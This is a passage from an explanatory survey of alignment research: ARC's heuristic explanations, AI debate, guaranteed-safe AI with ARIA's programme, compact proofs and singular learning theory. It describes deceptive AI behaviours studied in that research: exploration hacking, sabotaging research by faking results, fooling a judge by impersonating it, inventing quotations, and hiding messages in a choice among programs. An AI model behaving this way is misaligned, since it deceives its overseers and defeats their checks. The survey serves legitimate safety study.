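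### Matolcsi's objections

Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. By the time he left, Matolcsi was very skeptical that the plan could work.

Matolcsi's greatest concern was that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world that its training text describes, and an explanation of the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if it can also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact, a deceptive model will pass. Matolcsi did not see how ARC would decide which brute facts to accept.

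He also doubted that the search for explanations would focus on the right parts of the model. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards good explanations might use all its compute deriving the theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that is planning to deceive someone.

Another problem is that people often explain events in terms of someone's goals. A shopper expects full shelves because competent staff are supposed to fill them. Similarly, someone might explain the vault's camera footage by saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond. That explanation would be equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the picture.

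In 2025, an ARC researcher conceded that any realistic use of the method would have to deal with brute facts from data. After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano gave a bolder answer, that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess network's weights how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing games. Brute facts would come only from outside-world data, and ARC would favour simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should not take it for granted.

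Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer needs to decide which of a network's behaviours deserve an explanation. An algorithm would build up a single explanation during training, with roughly a trillion numbers for a network with a trillion weights. The estimator would handle unimportant details by spending more computing time on whatever question someone asked. ARC would still have to choose which facts to learn from the data, and he hopes to learn roughly the ones that the model learned.

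He accepted part of the point about goals. If an aligned AI builds another AI, nothing guarantees that the second one will be aligned, and ARC does not claim to solve that problem.

These replies answer Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line by requiring more of the method. Christiano acknowledged that they make the plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. They also make the plan easier to test, because if ARC cannot explain a chess network, it can no longer say that the network's behaviour was a brute fact. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively.

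### ARC's chances

Matolcsi recalled that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. He put it much lower, but thought the work had a decent chance of producing a useful technique.

In 2026, Christiano put ARC's chance of success at about 10%. Success would require finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, including networks trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot. ARC would also have to do this before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but he gives less than even odds to the other assumption, that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

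Christiano still considers this an exceptional opportunity, partly because the alternatives are weak. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. However, he told Patel that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Even finding out that quickly might leave little time to act on the result.

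## What can debate between AIs guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Debate, a method that Christiano helped to invent before he founded ARC, relies on the arguments that AIs make, whereas ARC looks inside a network for evidence of what it will do. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. Researchers in this program train ordinary language models, but they want to prove, as complexity theorists do, that an honest debater beats any dishonest one. They have proved several such theorems, all of which assume debaters that play well. Nobody has shown that training reliably produces such debaters.

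### Why a weak judge might reach the truth

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the debate game, in which two AIs, called Alice and Bob in most papers, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, a model can answer questions without holding a debate.

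The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16, and the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test them all. The right answer is six, and Alice claims seven. Alice must then say how many are in each half, and claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the count for the upper half is wrong and picks it. Alice splits that range, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the range from 13 to 16. Two rounds later Alice is defending the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge tests that number. For primes up to a billion, the same game takes 30 rounds.

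Irving and colleagues proved a general version. For any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took, there is a fast judge for which the game leads to the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. But to play perfectly, Bob has to know the true count in every range, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

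Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which appeared in debates between people, many of them on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. He has to guess, and Alice divides the range he chooses again. If the debate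 ends on one candidate out of a billion, the judge will almost always find that Alice is right that this candidate is not a factor.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this argument, because finding factors is obviously hard. They saw no such warning sign in the physics debates, and could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. To defend a wrong answer, a debater chooses a plausible subclaim that would support the answer and is about as likely to be true as false, then repeats the step. Before long, the debater is either defending something true or has several false claims to argue from.

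The judge cannot reject every long argument that a debater claims has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can make the same claim about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could respond by finding either a class of arguments in which debaters reliably locate flaws or a reason to trust what models have learned from data. Debate theorists have pursued the first approach, and Christiano's later work at ARC is closer to the second.

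### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the splitting. Alice writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, Bob points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a mistake by redoing the work, so honest debating takes little more computation than solving the problem. The paper proves that the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

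Human judgements vary, so a version was also proved for a judge whose answers are partly random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because its method is flawed. Alice must state how likely a person is to agree with that decision, say 75%. If Bob objects, people rate the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This version needs the task to be insensitive to small changes in judgement. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. Otherwise tiny biases could add up over a long review. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and can still be huge even though K is fixed. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step to confirm Alice's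 figure to within about 1/600.

Alice must also be able to write the argument out. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an argument that is short in steps an AI can follow may be far too long to write out in steps a person can check. AI assistants faced the same difficulty in ARC's vault example, where a predictor might know things that were impractical to explain. If the debaters go back to exploring one path through an argument too long to write down, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

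### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but changed what Bob has to do. Alice is now the prover, and Bob is an estimator who never has to find the flaw. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
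3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These imply a new probability for the main claim. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, and loses if it differs in the opposite direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

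In the large-number example, suppose Alice divides the candidate factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob says that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one contains a factor. These estimates imply that the number is not prime. If Alice picks a range at random and bets that it contains no factor, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

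Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice adopts in this game, some Bob with somewhat more computing power limits Alice's average reward to little more than its correct answers earn. They also proved that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least a fixed amount against any Bob, provided the argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. Bob could give each step a 1% chance of being wrong and say that exactly one is wrong. Each estimate would be off by only one percentage point, but together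 they would make a sound proof look certain to contain an error.

Alice therefore loses some debates even when her argument is correct, and debate can't solve problems that have only delicate proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because failures of stability make debate less useful but not less safe. They suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and reserving debate for evidence like that from drug trials.

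Stability also determines how much training is needed, because the number of debates required before the rewards carry a useful signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ten levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 2 and about a million if ρ is 4. Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for the ten in the example.

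The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its method for building one requires the right answer to every question, so nobody can use it. The result also holds only on average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability.

### From the theorem to a trained model

A corollary is that if stability holds and Alice knows the answers to its own subclaims, Alice answers almost every question correctly at the game's equilibrium, the point at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show before relying on this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns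 an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The AI works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then developers reset the data centre.

The developer must show that training reached an approximate equilibrium, that the system makes few mistakes there, that its error rate stays low in use, and that the remaining mistakes cannot add up to a disaster.

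The theorem helps with the claim about mistakes and suggests that debaters of feasible size can play the equilibrium, but it does not show that gradient descent finds such debaters. Training might stop at a point where small changes improve neither debater, even though a much better strategy exists. Buhl and colleagues worried most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain behaviour so that training cannot reinforce it. Reinforcement learning compares only the responses a model produces, so if Bob knows a decisive objection but never raises it, no reward can teach him to raise it.

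Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out. They suggested freezing Alice and training Bob further to see whether Alice's reward falls, or using ARC's heuristic explanations to predict whether training stopped because the debaters had run out of better moves or were avoiding them.

Debate also needs good human input. Random errors by judges should average out over training, but the debaters would learn to exploit a consistent bias. In practice, a model that imitates people would do much of the judging, and it could have its own biases. Prover-estimator debate also has no check against using a word in one sense in one subclaim and another elsewhere.

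Developers would keep training the system on debates while it was in use, to stop its behaviour from drifting. Buhl and colleagues assumed that each remaining mistake would do as much harm as possible, and argued that sabotage would still require many mistakes. The argument fails wherever one bad action is enough for sabotage. They judged that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### What training experiments have found

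Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge, and used the answer key only to measure the results. When the model was trained alone, it learned to fool the judge, and by 60% through training nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. When the model also played a critic that attacked each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training directly on the answer key.

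This is good evidence that debate can protect a weak judge, but it did so only after the researchers restricted the critic. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge by default. They also describe a similar experiment by another team, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them.

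The evidence on whether training reaches an equilibrium is mixed. Kenton and colleagues matched debaters from different stages of training against one another and found that both stopped improving after about 40% of the run, with no sign that their strategies were cycling. This suggests that training settled, but not that it settled on the best strategies. In a separate test with the answer key, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

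There is less experimental evidence about honest exploration. Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test, since a prompted model has no learned aim to protect. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) formally defines the behaviour and sorts its strategies by how much a model suppresses and why, which should make it easier to test for.

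In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models did not. A developer who replaced human judges with a cheaper model that imitates them could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

None of these experiments tests the prover-estimator theorem. In the maths experiment, the critic made one short objection and nobody divided an argument into subclaims, so there was little opportunity for an obfuscated argument.

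Debate is prosaic, because it trains today's kind of model by today's methods. Its theorems guarantee that the honest side does well whatever strategy its opponent uses, although for prover-estimator debate this holds only on average over questions. The theorems also assume that training finds good players, so they don't cover the worst case for training. Under the rules of ARC's 2021 game, a plausible story in which Bob withholds one objection would be enough to reject the method. Buhl and colleagues treat the same story as a gap in the argument, to be filled with evidence about the particular model.

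## Where do guaranteed-safe AI proposals fall?

The theorems about debate assume that training produces good debaters. Guaranteed-safe AI avoids such assumptions by not trusting the trained model at all. People write a mathematical description of the world and of what counts as acceptable, and the AI's output takes effect only after a separate program has checked it against that description. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

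Guaranteed-safe AI proposals share ARC's doubt that testing can catch deceptive alignment. They want AI to follow the path of civil engineering, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This goal is milder than it may sound, because modern bridges have a low failure rate but no proof that they will stand.

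### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Suppose an AI sets the heater on a chemical tank once a minute. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, for example that the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute, whatever the heater does. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that the temperature must never exceed 50 degrees. The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI could violate the specification if the world model is right.

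The world model in this example gives a range of temperatures rather than a single value, and the verifier has to allow for the whole range. In the formal definition, a world model takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set is useful when nobody can put a probability on something, such as what a particular person will do. The model can then list the possible behaviours, and the verifier must establish safety for each.

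Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 4: logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
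| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: an automated search for failures that also examines the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof that people can read and check |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a tester who stops after a limited time can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. At level 9, the probability of failure under the world model is certain to be no higher than the stated figure. Most current testing is near the bottom of the scale. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

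The specification is harder to write for harm than for a temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition as a starting point, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI sends an ambulance by a 12-minute route when an 8-minute route was available. The choice harmed the patient if the default is a 10-minute arrival, but not if it is a 15-minute arrival. Someone has to choose the default, and the proof holds only relative to that choice.

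### What a bound means when the world model may be wrong

A proof about the tank applies directly only to the model of the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for extending the result to the real tank. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the real system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute. Even though the verifier has proved that the temperature in the model can never exceed 50 degrees, the guaranteed chance that the real tank stays within that limit is 99.86% over a day (1,440 minutes) and only about 59% over a year. The true chance of a safe year could be much higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to an accident.

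Nobody can prove the figure of one in a million, since it describes how often the model is wrong about the world. It has to come from records, experiments or expert judgement, so the approach still relies partly on testing. Past records could also understate the figure, because an AI that searches widely for actions the verifier will accept may choose ones for which the model is wrong, much as the search in ARC's vault example found plans that fooled the camera.

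Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system that takes over when the two differ. They also suggest approving an AI for a fixed period only. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but the small chance of a modelling error in each period still adds up.

### An untrusted AI and a trusted checker

One of the paper's examples is translating software from the programming language C into Rust. The design works as follows:

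1. Programmers write the specification. For every permitted input the new program must give the same result as the old one, and it must not contain certain kinds of security flaw.
2. They write down the world model, which here consists of the inputs that can occur and what an attacker can do.
3. A language model writes the new program, along with a proof that it meets the specification under those assumptions.
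4. A checker goes through the proof line by line and rejects it if any step does not follow.
5. Only a program whose proof passes is allowed to run.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. People therefore need to understand the checker, the specification and the assumptions, but not how the language model works. A deceptively aligned model can't get a flawed proof accepted by behaving well in training, because its past behavior doesn't affect the check.

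A malicious program can still pass if the specification leaves something out. If the programmers forget to require that checking a password always takes the same time, the new program could give all the right answers and still let an attacker work out the password from small differences in timing.

The model could also hide a message in its choice among several correct programs, a problem ARC ran into when prize contestants proposed rewarding useful answers. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, suggests a defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). If the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only supply that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, so for those, designers would have to settle for limiting how much information the choice can carry.

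For physical systems, Ammann describes pairing the AI with a backup controller. In the tank example, the backup turns the heater off but needs a minute to take effect. At 44 degrees the AI may act freely, since the temperature can reach at most 47 in the next minute and 50 in the minute after, by which time the backup will have worked. At 45 degrees one more free choice could lead to 51, so the backup takes over immediately. The verifier checks only two minutes ahead and needs no information about how the AI makes its choices.

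The safety guarantee holds only if the world model is right. If a valve sticks when a tank is at 47 degrees and the temperature jumps by 5, the monitor will detect that the model was wrong only after the tank has reached 52.

### Proofs about the network itself

These designs check what an AI produces without examining the network. Proving something about a trained network is much harder, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project that ARC funded. They trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

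The researchers could prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs. That proof is exact but long, and for a larger network it would be impossible. To get shorter proofs, they studied the weights and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whichever number they attend to.

One proof uses this structure to avoid checking most inputs. Gross and colleagues proved, for example, that a network of this type must get the input 5, 20, 41, 17 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These combine the largest number (41) and the last number (17) with copies of just one of the others. They then only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs consider parts of the network separately and assume that the parts combine in the worst possible way.

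| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider parts of the network separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cheaper approximations of two parts | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is a success, since it takes about four million times less computation than the first and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. But the later proofs guarantee far less than the networks achieve, and some guarantee almost nothing. The networks in those rows are no worse, but the proofs have to allow for combinations of errors that never occur.

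Gross and colleagues found a clear case of this in the attention calculation, which multiplies several tables of numbers together. Each table follows a simple pattern, with small deviations. A proof that keeps only the patterns and allows for the worst combination of deviations gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Multiplying out the full tables avoids this but makes the proof longer. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a neural network. They suggest falling back on heuristic arguments, which would presume the unexplained errors are unrelated.

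Errors grow quickly with depth. If each layer can triple any error it receives and adds one unit of its own, a proof that uses no other information must allow for an error of 29,524 units after ten layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a layer-by-layer proof of this general kind. Earlier compact proofs had to be written by hand for each network and task. The new method builds one from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's activity as a combination of recognisable features. It gives an informative bound for single layers of a small model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model.

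Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reached a similar limit with a different approach. They bounded how far such a stand-in network can depart from the real one when someone swaps words for synonyms. They could do this for separate layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but existing verifiers do not scale to the full network. They then retrained one stand-in to make it easier to verify, which cut the bound on its error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20. GPT-2 itself is probably part of the problem, since it changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest rewordings.

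### Can anyone model the world, or harm, well enough?

The main objection to guaranteed-safe AI concerns the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to rule out certain failures in the rover's software, but they had no proof about the landing, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk.

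Dickson argued that the most worrying AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably refuse dangerous sequences. In Dickson's view, predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. For misinformation from a chatbot, he doubted that anyone could say which people's minds the model should include. He concluded that researchers might at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

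Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. The claim that the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute is correct whether it rises by 1 degree or 2.9, and making that claim doesn't require simulating the molecules in the tank. For viruses, she proposes asking whether any protein in the virus could get it into a human cell. That means modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If none of the pairs lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone.

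This answers Dickson's claim that only a whole-body simulation would do, but the rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies, which work by getting into cells. Ammann adds steps to let useful sequences through, and acknowledges that the complete scheme is too hard for current capabilities. One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this sort are feasible, and thought a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection is weak, because the monitor is there to test the model on which the guarantee depends.

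Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to Dickson in the essay's comments that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience and that engineers base their models on them. A commenter answered that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws and mostly fit the models to measurements. The 2024 paper acknowledges that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on the state of human cells, which the laws of physics do not specify.

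A different commenter, who favours software that comes with proofs, raised what may be the hardest problem for the specification. Proving that a program harms nothing else is much harder than proving that it does what its author wants. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a distant database server, and to rule that out the proof would have to cover every system the program could reach. Forbidding the program to affect anything would solve this but make the program useless.

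Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that such limits are theoretical as well as practical. The paper reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that works in every case. Omohundro responds to arguments of this kind that engineers need to verify only the systems they have designed to be verifiable, not every possible system.

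Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that people understand well. This leaves out the general-purpose assistants that concern most alignment researchers. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supported using AI to write verified software but did not think it could replace safety work on general AI. He thought that writing verified software instead of building general AI would be uncompetitive, which alone would be enough to reject the approach under Christiano's 2021 rules. Verified infrastructure also does not constrain an AI that acts outside it, a gap that Omohundro called "potentially huge".

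### Cheaper proofs, and ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed-safe AI since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. Its aims have since changed considerably.

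In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why the agency had dropped a plan to fund a machine-learning team. Each new leading model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs.

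The agency then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned its applications work towards cybersecurity. The first-round projects continue, including one on medicine supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, a funding call that ran until 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly through verified software and infrastructure.

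ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because it is urgent, but Dickson's objection is also weakest for software, because a program's behaviour is easier to describe exactly than a biological virus's. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people aboard. The drawback was that the labour of proving the software correct scaled poorly with the size of the system.

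AI is removing much of that cost. Claude's part in the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves little doubt that machines can find difficult proofs. In step 3 of the software design, a language model can now attempt proofs that no company would have paid experts to write, and the checker rejects the invalid ones.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the other steps. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning long before anyone proved it. But there is no agreed statement of "this plan will not hurt anyone", and proving the wrong statement doesn't help. In 2024, Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably get better at proving, and based his argument on modelling and specification. Ammann's thesis takes much the same view of where the risk lies. As proofs become plentiful, trust comes to depend on the specifications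 and assumptions, which people must examine carefully.

AI can also help write the specifications, for instance by finding surprising cases that a draft would allow. But an untrusted AI that wrote a specification unsupervised could leave out whatever it planned to do. Ammann therefore wants people to be able to audit the formal models and does not want to fully automate their construction. According to the thesis, how much AI helps also depends on how aligned and reliable it is. ARIA is monitoring whether current alignment methods keep working as models improve, so its programme still partly faces the problem that guaranteed-safe AI was meant to avoid.

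Even if proofs become easy to produce, a network that fails on some inputs cannot be validly proved never to fail. For true claims, better provers may shorten the proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote by hand, but not if a network's small errors cancel out for no reason that anyone can state briefly.

### Worst-case within a model, prosaic in part

Guaranteed-safe AI applies a worst-case standard to the AI that proposes programs. The checker must reject a bad program whether it comes from a careless AI or a deceptive one. The standard also covers everything the world model leaves open, such as every temperature rise of up to 3 degrees. It does not cover errors in the world model, for which the research proposals rely on a probability, a monitor and a backup. In ARC's 2021 game, a breaker could defeat the tank's guarantee by describing a case in which the valve sticks.

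The proposals are prosaic about only one part of the system, the proposing AI. It can be a language model trained by today's methods, as in the translation example, and Dalrymple and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about how developers produce it. Safety depends on the readable world model, the audited specification and the small checker, which do not have to come from gradient descent. The design would still work if another kind of AI replaced neural networks, so its core is not prosaic if the test is whether a program relies on paradigm continuity. ARIA's present programme is closer to prosaic work, since it is counting on the next few generations of language models to write the proofs.

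Compact proofs are fully prosaic because they concern the weights of trained transformers. They formally guarantee an average-case property, a network's average accuracy over all its inputs. A network with a proven accuracy of 95.3% may still be wrong on nearly one input in twenty, and the proof does not identify which ones.

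## Where does singular learning theory fall?

Compact proofs start from an already trained network, whereas singular learning theory is about which of the many networks that fit the data a learning process will settle on. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory over more than two decades as a branch of Bayesian statistics. The mathematician Daniel Murfet leads the research at Timaeus, an organisation started in October 2023 that applies the theory to AI alignment. The work is prosaic, because it concerns large networks trained on data, and its mathematics is about averages. Its researchers want more assurance than averages can give, but they do not expect to prove that a neural network is safe.

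### Why neural networks are "singular"

A straight line fitted to a set of points has one best slope and height, and changing either changes its predictions. A neural network can behave identically with different weights. In networks whose neurons have a cut-off at zero, like those in ARC's random-weight tests, doubling all the weights that feed into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting that behaviour. Statisticians call a model singular when some changes to its parameters make no difference in this way. Several standard theorems fail for singular models, including the theorem that estimates settle into a bell curve around the true value as data accumulate.

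In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet called the doubling and halving "boring" because it can be done anywhere in such a network. The theory is useful because different solutions to the same task have different amounts of slack.

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much a trained network's weights can vary without greatly increasing its loss, the average error that training reduces. A lower λ means they can vary more. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε worse shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. If the loss depends on a single weight w and equals w², the qualifying range runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss equals w⁴, λ is 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the range a hundredfold for w² but only tenfold for w⁴. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss is a sum of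 ten squares, one per weight, λ is 5, and if only eight of those weights affect the loss, λ is 4.

The local learning coefficient is the value of λ around a particular solution. A lower value means that more weight settings do nearly the same job, which makes the solution simpler in the theory's sense. A simpler solution in this sense need not have a shorter description. Murfet compares it to a set of instructions, which can be brief and still useless if one small slip ruins the result. For a class of idealised computers, Murfet showed that Bayesian learning trades some brevity for tolerance of errors. This affects arguments about deceptive alignment, some of which assume that training favours networks with short descriptions. Murfet thinks that assumption is wrong, although the worry about deceptive alignment may still be justified.

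### The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and revises it as data arrive. After n examples, the data have multiplied the probability of a setting with average loss L by about e^(−nL). Nearby settings add to a solution's total, but only those within about 1/n of its loss still count for much, and their volume is about (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the main part of Watanabe's free-energy formula:

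F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the solution with the lowest free energy F holds most of the probability.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50. Solution B is less accurate but simpler, with a loss of 0.012 and λ = 20.

| Data points (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,041 | 816 | B |
| 170,000 | 2,302 | 2,281 | B |
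| 190,000 | 2,508 | 2,523 | A |
| 500,000 | 5,656 | 6,262 | A |

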